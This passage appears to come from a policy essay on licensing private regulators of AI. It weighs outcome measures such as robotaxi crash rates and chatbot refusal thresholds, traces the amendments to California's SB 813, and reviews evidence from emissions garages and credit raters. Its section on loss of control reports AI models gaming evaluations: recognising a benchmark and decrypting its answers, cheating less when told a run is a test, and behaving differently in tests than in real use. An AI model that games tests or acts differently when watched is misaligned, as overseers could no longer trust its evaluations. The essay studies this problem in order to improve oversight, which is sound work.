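An independent comparison, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. This preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate rests on 64 crashes over about 50 million miles. If those crashes are treated as a random count, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, still far below the human rate. The results varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate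 in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4 per cent higher in Austin.

Identifying those 64 crashes took a good deal of judgment. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports that operators of highly automated vehicles had sent to the federal government. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents where a human was driving, incidents away from public roads, and events that barely qualified as crashes, such as a parking-gate arm hitting a car. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 per cent.

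For cars with nobody at the wheel or controls, the share was a little under a fifth. If Teoh and colleagues had counted every incident, Waymo's driverless rate would have been around seven per million miles, well above the human rate. That comparison would have been unfair because human drivers don't report most scrapes, but it shows that the definition of a crash can reverse the result. Federal reporting thresholds have been closer to those for police reports since June 2025, which should help. Teoh and colleagues say that reading descriptions by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

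Missing mileage data is a bigger problem, because no national rule requires companies to report it. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the raw number of self-driving incidents rises very slightly over time, while the number per mile driven in California falls. Neither trend is statistically significant, but an agency with only the raw count could not assess whether driving was becoming safer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. This method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes too often.

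Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on how an operator describes its crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

A licence could rest on crash rates today if government made mileage reports compulsory and fixed the definition of a crash in advance. Measuring rarer outcomes would take much more driving. Waymo reports 0.02 crashes with serious or worse injuries per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.22. At the human rate, a fleet would have only about two such crashes in 10 million miles, so a record of none over that distance would be weak evidence that it was safer than human drivers.

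Nobody has yet measured how a private regulator would affect such figures. If the target were the crash rate of an average human driver, a private regulator with Waymo as its only client could meet it without doing any work. The target would need to be close to what the clients could achieve with effort, and government would need to revise it as the cars improved.

### The everyday behaviour of chatbots

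China's standard for generative AI sets numerical targets for chatbots. The version that the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 requires a provider to build two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that its model should refuse and one that it should answer. A test draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank. Hadfield and Clark report that the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, which allows up to 15 mistakes on each sample of 300.

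The thresholds work well as a pair because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first bank and fail the second, while a model that answered everything would do the reverse. To meet both, a provider has to train its model to tell the two kinds of questions apart, which is harder than making it more cautious.

A pass shows that the model usually recognises forbidden requests of the types in the bank. It is much weaker evidence about harm to users. If a model wrongly answers 5 per cent of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, a user who tries ten phrasings of a request has about a 40 per cent chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled user may do better by learning from each refusal. The test also doesn't measure what people do with the answers. Some harms involve no forbidden question, as when a chatbot gives bad medical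 advice or encourages a delusion over several weeks. Many of the questions that a Chinese model must refuse are political, so the score partly measures compliance with censorship.

Developers could get closer to the outcome by examining real conversations. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 100,000 conversations and find 20 replies that seriously endangered the user. The rate is 2 per 10,000 conversations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.1 per 10,000. Unlike an agency trying to obtain robotaxi mileage, a developer already knows the denominator, which is the number of conversations its model has had. A private regulator with access to the logs could repeat the measurement every month and see whether its requirements were working.

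Reviewers who read chatbot conversations could count dangerous replies, but this would still not measure injuries. Injuries are hard to link to replies, because a person who is harmed after talking to a chatbot might have been harmed anyway. Chatbots also have no obvious benchmark comparable to the human driver for self-driving cars. Reading users' conversations raises privacy concerns, and reviewers will disagree about what counts as dangerous.

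These problems are difficult but look solvable, and the main thing missing now seems to be effort. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that far more attention and money go to testing AI before release than to monitoring it afterwards. Best practices and even common terms for monitoring are still at an early stage.

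### Severe misuse and loss of control

Governments have no comparable record for severe misuse or loss of control, and as the earlier calculation for bioweapons showed, they would learn little by waiting for one. Regulators would have to rely on capability tests, which measure what a model could do if somebody misused it or it acted on its own, and safeguard tests, which measure whether refusals, filters and monitoring would stop it from doing so. These tests are informative only if models behave the same way in them as they would outside them.

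Newer models often notice when somebody is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

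If a model notices a test but behaves as usual, the noticing may not matter. Anthropic looked for changes in behaviour when it audited Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its most advanced models. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

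A small experiment did measure the effect in a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, changed little, from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a few days and used only one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a licence capped cheating at 10 per cent, these results would put Fable 5.2 within the limit only when the prompt included the line.

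In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models at OpenAI responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long test task with how they made similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests overstated the danger. This is the opposite of what would happen if models behaved better when they knew they were being observed. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. A correct description and a false one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. This might also explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed that the test was about behaviour.

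An agency could correct for tests that always understated danger by about the same amount, but it would have much more trouble correcting for an error whose size and direction depend on what each model infers about the test. Hsu and Arnesen could detect the error because OpenAI had comparable decisions from real use, but no developer has a large stock of real bioweapons attempts for the same comparison.

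Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure because the important tasks now take people a long time and often have no answer that a computer can check. METR tracks progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

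METR also set tasks that require judgment, because AI that could do AI research with little help might improve faster than people could oversee it. One task was to design a new evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the results useful, but that the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on tasks requiring judgment, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

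Even the checkable tasks give imprecise results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. But if METR misjudged how long typical people need, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples do not represent equal progress, because going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend is good evidence that capabilities are growing quickly, but the measure is too imprecise to support a licence that requires extra safeguards above 24 hours.

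Access to a developer's internal evidence helps only up to a point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Although METR could publish its main conclusions, readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. A licensing agency could demand the unredacted version, but it would then have the same difficulty as METR, because much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

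### The measurement trap

Gasser and colleagues argue that these are symptoms of a general problem, which they call the measurement trap. They build on the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that people who know how they will be assessed work to improve the measure instead of what it was supposed to track. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how its diesel cars ran during them. With AI, this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Developers train and select models for their test scores, so a model can learn to do well on tests without becoming safer. Gasser and colleagues conclude that every metric eventually becomes unreliable and that better tests only delay this.

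They overstate parts of this. They write that models learn from an evaluation while it is going on, but a model's parameters do not normally change during a test. The model may recognise the test, or developers may train it on similar ones later. Tests that developers never see should therefore last longer than public ones. The problem is also much smaller where the measure directly counts the harm. A robotaxi has to avoid crashes to do well on crash counts, although its owner could underreport them.

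Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures that constrain one another, as the Chinese refusal thresholds do, instead of a single score. They say every major evaluation framework should have an expiry date, after which evaluators must show that it still works. Oversight bodies should regularly review whether their metrics still track the risks they are meant to measure, and look for warning signs such as a sudden run of near-perfect scores or test results that improve while real-world results do not. Evaluation should involve several evaluators with different incentives. They also envisage a body whose main job would be to evaluate the evaluations.

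Their advice partly supports the objection. Because they distrust metrics, they want oversight to specify procedures, including who makes decisions, how, and what counts as evidence of harm, rather than outcomes chosen in advance. But these procedures would demand much more than checking whether an auditor followed its manual, since reviewers would ask whether the manual still predicts anything.

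To check a metric, reviewers need something to compare it with. Gasser and colleagues give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose mirror passed its tests because the testing instrument was faulty. Engineers discovered the mistake when the telescope sent back blurred pictures. Reviewers of a chatbot test could find similar signs of error in real conversations. For a bioweapons test, they could compare one test with another or consult experts, but they might have no real-world evidence of an error until an attack.

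### What a government could write into each licence

A licence to regulate self-driving cars could contain a true outcome target. It could, for instance, require every client to report its mileage, and require the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for clients' police-reportable crash rate to stay below half the human rate. Waymo would have passed on the IIHS figures, since its upper limit was about 1.6 crashes per million miles and half the human rate was about 2.0. A new private regulator whose clients had driven only a million miles would fail even if they had no crashes, because the upper limit would still be about 3.7. Government would therefore need provisional licences for newcomers. It should also set separate limits for different cities, because good results in Phoenix could otherwise hide poor ones in San Francisco.

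For chatbots, the licence could cap the rate of dangerous replies in random samples of real conversations, with a second cap on refusals of harmless requests. It would have to define a dangerous reply and specify who draws the sample and who reviews it. A private regulator could lose its licence if its clients exceeded either cap, so the condition would depend on chatbots' behaviour, though not on a count of injuries. No government could choose sensible caps until somebody had published baseline rates.

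For bioweapons misuse or loss of control, a government could state the outcome it wants, but it could not specify a rate of harm to use in checking whether a private regulator had achieved it. It could require specific capability and safeguard tests, set scores above which a developer must add protections, and give those scores an expiry date. It could also require private regulators to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use wherever both exist, and to show a government agency all their evidence, including anything a developer wants to keep from the public. The agency could revoke a licence for breaking any of these terms, all of which concern tests and procedures.

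## What recent AI bills and laws actually require of private verifiers

California nearly held private AI verifiers to measured results, but legislators dropped the idea before the bill, SB 813, became law. State Senator Jerry McNerney authored the bill and Fathom sponsored it. Legislators amended it eight times in 17 months, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive texts, votes, committee analyses and letters from both sides.

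No version of SB 813 required AI companies to hire a verifier, so the bill was never a full regulatory market. But each version had to specify how the state would choose private verifiers and when it could dismiss them, which makes the bill's history useful for testing the claim that licensing criteria become procedural.

### How SB 813 changed

In March 2025, McNerney rewrote the bill to propose "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which later versions called IVOs. The attorney general would designate an organisation if its plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the AI systems it certified. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a defence against a lawsuit, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

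The attorney general would have judged applicants mostly by their staff, their methods and their independence from the AI industry. An organisation could have had its designation revoked for submitting a misleading plan, systematically failing to follow its plan, losing its independence, continuing to use methods that new technology had made obsolete, or certifying a system that caused "significant harm". Even at this stage, the state would have chosen verifiers largely on procedure, but the last ground would have let it dismiss one because of an outcome.

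The Senate Judiciary Committee objected strongly to the legal protection. It imagined a company that put a certified self-driving system on the road despite noticing serious safety problems. If the car killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable. In May 2025 McNerney reduced the protection to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The Senate Appropriations Committee still held the bill back later that month. McNerney revived SB 813 in January 2026, and it was still moving through the legislature that July. Weil wrote that month that the bill had failed, which was true only of the 2025 version.

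The January 2026 version went furthest towards measuring outcomes. For each risk that an IVO wanted to cover, its plan had to define an acceptable level of risk, name metrics, set a target for each metric and explain how the IVO would check that verified systems kept meeting the targets. A new state commission would judge the plans and could revoke an IVO's designation if a verified system caused "a material harm" of the type that the IVO covered. This version also removed the legal protection for developers.

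Under this version, an IVO for companion chatbots could have set a target of no more than 2 dangerous replies per 10,000 conversations and checked a sample every month. But the IVO would have proposed the target itself, whereas in Hadfield and Clark's scheme the government sets the outcome. The commission could only have accepted or rejected the plan, not modified it. An applicant would have had good reason to propose targets that its likely clients already met.

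In June 2026 McNerney gave the commission the job of writing two standards, which brought the bill closer to their scheme in one respect. The minimum standard would cover compliance with state law, and the advanced standard would cover systems that went well beyond it and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety. IVOs would be the auditors with the expertise to apply the advanced standard.

However, the same amendment removed harm as a ground for dismissing a verifier. The new grounds were failing to follow standards, misrepresenting facts, having conflicts of interest, keeping poor records, and conduct that cast doubt on the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence. The phrase "demonstrable outcomes" therefore made the bill look more outcome-based than it was, because IVOs would look for those outcomes in their clients' systems, while the state would judge the IVOs by their own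 conduct.

Amendments on 24 August removed the commission, both standards and the phrase "demonstrable outcomes" from the bill. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state department, would designate IVOs instead. The bill still defined an AI audit as a check on whether a system met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements of state law. Two days later, McNerney redefined it as a check on "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed for compliance. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, the Senate agreed by 37 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

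| Version | Basis for designation | Grounds for removal | Legal benefit for developers | Is use compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Plan ensures acceptable mitigation of risk, judged by staff, methods and independence | Misleading plan, failure to follow it, lost independence, obsolete methods, or significant harm from a certified system | Defence against injury and damage claims | No |
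| May 2025 | As in March, with minimum requirements for plans | As in March | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | No |
| January 2026 | As in May, but the plan must include a level of acceptable risk, metrics and targets | As in March, except that the harm must be "material" and of the type the IVO covers | None | No |
| June–July 2026 | Ability to assess safety, verify that risk is appropriate and judge "demonstrable outcomes" | Breach of standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, doubtful integrity or competence | None in June; from July, a court may take an audit into account | No |
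| 24 August 2026 | Ability to assess risks and identify metrics, expert staff, no dependence on the company assessed | As in June, plus lapses in cybersecurity | As in July | No, and the text makes this explicit |
| Signed law | As on 24 August, but financial ties are allowed if they do not affect judgment | As on 24 August, plus misrepresentation in the application | As in July | No, and the text makes this explicit |

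### What the signed law asks of a verifier

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires an applicant to submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also align its criteria with existing audit standards as far as practicable. A verifier can lose its designation for failing to keep adequate documentation. Staff, independence, methods and records are the standard subjects of process accreditation.

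Suppose an IVO approves ten chatbots, and three of them later contribute to serious injuries. The January text would have let the commission revoke the IVO's designation for the injuries alone, but under the law the agency would have to connect them to one of the listed grounds. The agency could cite "competence" and argue that a competent verifier would have found the dangers, but an IVO that had carefully followed an accepted method could reply that the method was at fault. The agency might find it easier to remove an IVO that had missing files, even if none of the chatbots it approved had contributed to an injury.

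The agency would also have trouble finding out about the injuries. The 2025 and January 2026 versions required verifiers to report each year on the risks they had observed, the combined results of their assessments and whether companies had carried out the remedies the verifiers prescribed. The law requires only a summary of the IVO's standards and methods, along with any changes to its governance, funding or application details, so an IVO could comply without reporting how any system had performed.

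Little language about outcomes remains in the law. Applicants must name metrics, but the law sets no target values and does not require applicants to propose any. The agency must consider an IVO's abilities in relation to AI systems "in operation", which at least refers to real use. The word "harm" appears only in a clause under which a court in a lawsuit may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. Still, the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its procedures, and the statutory lists are minimums, so they do not prevent it from also considering outcomes among an IVO's clients.

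The new definition of an audit makes the law seem more procedural than IVOs' work may turn out to be. A covered audit examines internal controls, but the state designates IVOs for their expertise in assessing risk, and they do not have to carry out compliance audits in order to register. Anthropic emphasised this difference in its letter of support. Audits look at controls, it wrote, while IVOs can "technically assess advanced AI models themselves". An IVO could therefore spend most of its time attacking models, even though the state had chosen it for its staff, methods and independence. (The drafting is untidy, because the law also defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor and an AI auditor as somebody who conducts covered audits.)

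A companion law covers auditors who are not IVOs. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell a covered audit without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. These rules also concern conduct, and legislators loosened at least one of them. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

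SB 813 changed in a similar way. The text of 24 August excluded any verifier with "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The final text drops "financial" from this test. An IVO may take payment from the company at market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer can still hire a different IVO the next year, or stop using IVOs altogether, since the law does not require them.

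### What supporters and opponents wanted

The bill's supporters described it as outcome-based. Fathom praised an "outcome-based, IVO-centered approach" that it said would create a race to the top. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported both SB 813 and AB 1405. It wrote, in a passage reproduced by CalMatters, that California would set outcomes such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and that independent experts would verify whether AI systems achieved them. Both were writing about earlier versions of the bill, and Omidyar's account fairly described the June version. The emphasis had changed by the time the bill was signed. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, lists requirements for expertise, credible methods and independence, but none for results.

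Fathom also had an interest of its own. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in 2025 that Fathom hoped to become a designated verifier and that, by Fathom's own estimate, only a handful of organisations were qualified. That estimate may have been right, but so few verifiers would provide little of the competition that regulatory markets need.

The California Chamber of Commerce complained in 2025 that the bill lacked objective criteria, and asked what would count as "significant harm" or "heightened care". In 2026 it argued that the proposed commission's seven members could not have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Established standards bodies, it said, bring together thousands of specialists over many years. It also feared that separate California criteria would raise costs, especially for small firms.

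The most detailed criticism of the late text came from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. It welcomed the removal of the commission and the state standards but still opposed the bill. It thought California was licensing verifiers before deciding which uses of AI needed verification, and that the criteria for choosing verifiers were too loose. Applicants did not need a minimum level of experience, a record of successful assessments, recognised accreditation or independent validation of their methods. The alliance wanted the state to build on existing accreditation processes instead.

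The alliance's point about the criteria was reasonable, but it also welcomed the removal of standards that could have given the agency a firmer basis for assessing applicants. Its proposal for independent validation could make a procedural licence much more informative. If an IVO's method rated some hiring systems as fair and others as biased, someone could compare those ratings with the systems' later decisions. This would not work for bioweapons testing, because there is no similar record to compare the ratings with.

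After the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. Bogen also said that safety auditing works best with defined expectations. SB 813 no longer contains any, although working groups will help the agency identify existing standards. OpenAI called California's laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments.

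### Illinois, Connecticut, Ohio and Congress

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires annual third-party audits of companies that develop large AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to CalMatters, which draws on California legislative committees' analyses. Each developer must write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks its compliance. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. State officials can see the reports, and developers must publish summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

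The Illinois law is management-based regulation with a private auditor added. An audit could usefully catch a developer that skipped its own safety tests. But if the plan contained only weak tests and the developer ran them all, the auditor could truthfully report that the developer had complied. The law shows that making audits compulsory does not by itself make them assess outcomes. However, it is weak evidence that licences come to check procedure over time, because Illinois set out to audit compliance from the start.

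A federal proposal comes closer to a regulatory market. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check whether they complied with the act and judge whether their plans, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate. A federal centre would license IVOs and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. It could suspend or revoke the licence of an IVO that broke the act's requirements.

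Judging adequacy is more demanding than the compliance audit in Illinois, because an IVO could conclude that a developer had followed a bad plan. But the licence would still depend on the IVO's qualifications and conduct. The federal centre would have an advantage over California's agency because it would both receive the IVOs' findings and evaluate AI systems itself, so it could notice when an IVO had passed a model that the centre's own staff found dangerous. As the committee summarises it, though, the draft does not make that mistake a separate ground for revoking the licence.

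Trahan has also proposed the FRONTIER Act. The news outlet Transformer reported in December 2026 that Congress had not passed the bill and that its revised text set no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, verifiers would have no federal outcome target to meet.

Fathom reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in HB 5222, in which IVOs assess whether products meet safety standards set by the state. The pilot had been in an earlier version of SB 5, a separate bill that became law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. Under that earlier version, the Department of Consumer Protection could have approved up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

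The difference between these descriptions matters because a verifier that checks legal compliance will look for whatever the law demands, which may be a disclosure or a written policy, while a state safety standard could limit how often a product gives dangerous answers. The earlier version also called for an outside evaluation of the pilot. With only five verifiers, an evaluator could give several of them the same product and compare their verdicts, which would at least show how much the verdict depended on the choice of verifier.

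Ohio legislators have also proposed an IVO scheme, HB 628. TechNet cited the bill and Connecticut's pilot as evidence that developers would soon face conflicting state frameworks.

### Why the outcomes disappeared from SB 813

SB 813 ended up with procedural criteria, but legislators had reasons to change it other than the difficulty of measuring outcomes, which is the objection's explanation for procedural licences.

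Cost is the most obvious explanation for the changes of 24 August, which removed the commission. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which let the bill go forward on 13 August, described the commission's annual cost to the state as unknown but likely in the tens of millions of dollars. Part of that money was for experts who would turn the working groups' advice into standards. The commission would have been cheaper if good standards for AI safety had already existed, so its cost partly reflects the measurement problem.

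Lobbying probably mattered too. In July the bill's listed opponents included TechNet, the Chamber of Commerce and a regional business association. By 30 August the only listed opponent was the Business Software Alliance. This looks like a successful compromise, though some groups may not have sent a letter about the final text. Trial lawyers and consumer groups also got their way, since they had opposed the legal protection that was removed from the bill. The state's Department of Technology objected that the commission would duplicate work under an existing AI law, and the final version gave the commission's job to the agency that contains the department.

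None of this explains why harm stopped being a ground for dismissing a verifier in June, when the commission was gaining powers. In the letters that the committees quoted, nobody asked McNerney to delete it. The Chamber asked for a clearer definition of harm, and a coalition of consumer and technology groups complained that the test made it too hard to dismiss a verifier. A more likely reason is that McNerney had just joined SB 813 to AB 1405. The new grounds applied to registered AI auditors generally, and they resemble a profession's disciplinary rules. In July the bill gained more accounting terms, including "internal controls" and "operational effectiveness", and the commission gained a seat for an accountant. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations that adopt the forms outsiders expect.

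The harm clause was also flawed because it covered any material harm, regardless of how widely people used the system. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a month and one in a million leads to serious harm. That is ten harms a month, and the commission could have dismissed the chatbot's verifier over any of them. It would presumably have used its discretion, but verifiers of popular products would have had little idea when it would dismiss them. A limit on the rate of harm would have been much fairer.

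Legislators removed the outcome provisions for every kind of AI at once, which counts against the idea that difficulty of measurement was the main cause. If it had been, we would expect them to have kept the provisions where outcomes are easy to count, such as a crash-rate condition for verifiers of self-driving cars, and relied on procedure for bioweapons. The removal is also bad news for regulatory markets, because it suggests that even a measurable outcome may be left out of a licence.

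However, SB 813 covered everything from hiring software to the most advanced models, and a single set of criteria had to suit them all. A condition that made sense for cars would have been meaningless for many other systems, so the rules for the easy cases may have been limited to what also worked for the hardest ones. The Chamber raised a similar problem when it complained that seven commissioners would judge every industry. A bill limited to self-driving cars would have been a better test.

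When the Government Operations Agency writes its criteria, it could still require IVOs that verify self-driving cars to report their clients' crashes and mileage, and make keeping the designation depend on those figures. If it did this for cars but relied on procedure for bioweapons testing, that would support the claim that measurement determines the form of a licence much more strongly than the history of SB 813 does.

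## What data on competing inspectors and accreditors show

No government has run a regulatory market for AI long enough to produce data on it, but garages, credit rating agencies and hospital accreditors already compete for business from those they judge. Data on them help test the objection's claims that competition rewards leniency once licences depend on procedure and that the resulting scheme is no better than ordinary accreditation. Economists have randomly assigned auditors to clients in some trials, but nobody did this with inspectors in these markets, so each result needs checking against other explanations.

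### Garages that want their customers back

New York State licenses private garages to carry out the emissions tests it requires for cars. Drivers can choose any licensed garage. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere.

Most of these garages also repair cars, so a loyal customer is worth much more to them than the inspection fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that servicing and repairs for one common model cost more than $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of what they charge for repairs as gross margin. The paper also found that drivers whose cars failed inspection were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

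To see whether competition made garages lenient, they analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. Each additional rival raised the chance of a pass by 0.089 percentage points. Since only 7 per cent of cars fail, each extra rival turned slightly more than one failure in a hundred into a pass.

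Two comparisons suggest that pass rates rose because garages were competing for customers, rather than for another reason such as better-kept cars in crowded neighbourhoods. At the 442 garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose, pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

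The most revealing comparison is between older and newer cars, because one way of cheating is much harder on newer ones. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also resets several indicators, which stay "unset" until somebody has driven the car for a while. Federal guidelines let a car from model years 1996 to 2000 pass with two unset indicators, but a newer car with only one. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and that of the newer cars by almost nothing. This is good evidence that the extra passes came from manipulation. It also suggests that a better test can limit the damage from competition even when the inspectors' incentives stay the same.

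Regulatory markets depend on newcomers to bring new methods, and new garages responded more strongly to competition than established ones. Each extra nearby rival raised a new garage's pass rate about four times as much as an established garage's. However, new garages without nearby rivals were stricter than established ones. By Bennett and colleagues' figures, new garages became more lenient than established ones only when they had about five rivals nearby.

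The main weakness of the study is that garages choose where to open, and they may prefer places where drivers already expect an easy pass. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively show that competition caused the leniency. They probably also missed some competition, since drivers will travel more than two blocks for a pass. Earlier studies of an older kind of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. A rival on the same street can explain only a small part of fraud that common.

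Fixed prices may also have made things worse, because a garage could not win customers by charging less. Private regulators of AI could presumably cut their fees, which would give them an honest way to compete but also a reason to save money by testing less.

In 2010 New York officials made nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109. Fewer than one garage in a hundred lost its licence, so *p* was low in the earlier condition for keeping a private regulator strict. The gain from keeping customers happy was apparently large enough for many garages to take the risk.

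### Credit ratings and slow feedback

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. Many pension funds are allowed to hold only bonds with an "investment-grade" rating, and regulators use ratings to decide how much capital banks and insurers need. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Investors want the rating to be accurate, but the company wants it to be high so that it can borrow more cheaply.

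Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business. Fitch, a much smaller agency, began to expand under new managers in 1989 and later grew through mergers. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

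Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched the market's view of the bonds less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one estimate, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

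Becker and Milbourn found evidence against several other explanations. Fitch's share was unrelated to growth in debt or to profits, so its expansion did not seem to follow booms in borrowing. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as accurately in the industries where Fitch did well, so defaults there were probably not harder to predict. The bonds Fitch rated tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies, so it did not seem to be picking stronger companies.

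These checks make the result more convincing, but industries can still differ in unmeasured ways. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the effect of Fitch's share with this problem in mind. They weighed Becker and Milbourn's explanation against the view that agencies don't inflate ratings for fear of losing their reputations. Researchers therefore still dispute whether competition caused the decline.

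The evidence on government credit ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS itself seems to have been relatively lenient in order to win business. The agencies inflated ratings less when regulators put more pressure on them, which suggests supervision can offset some of the effect of competition.

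Defaults are easy to recognise, but Becker and Milbourn point out that they are infrequent and can come long after the rating, so feedback is slow and imprecise. In the meantime, an agency's main reason to be accurate is the future income from a good reputation. A new competitor reduces that income, just as price competition reduces the value of a private regulator's licence.

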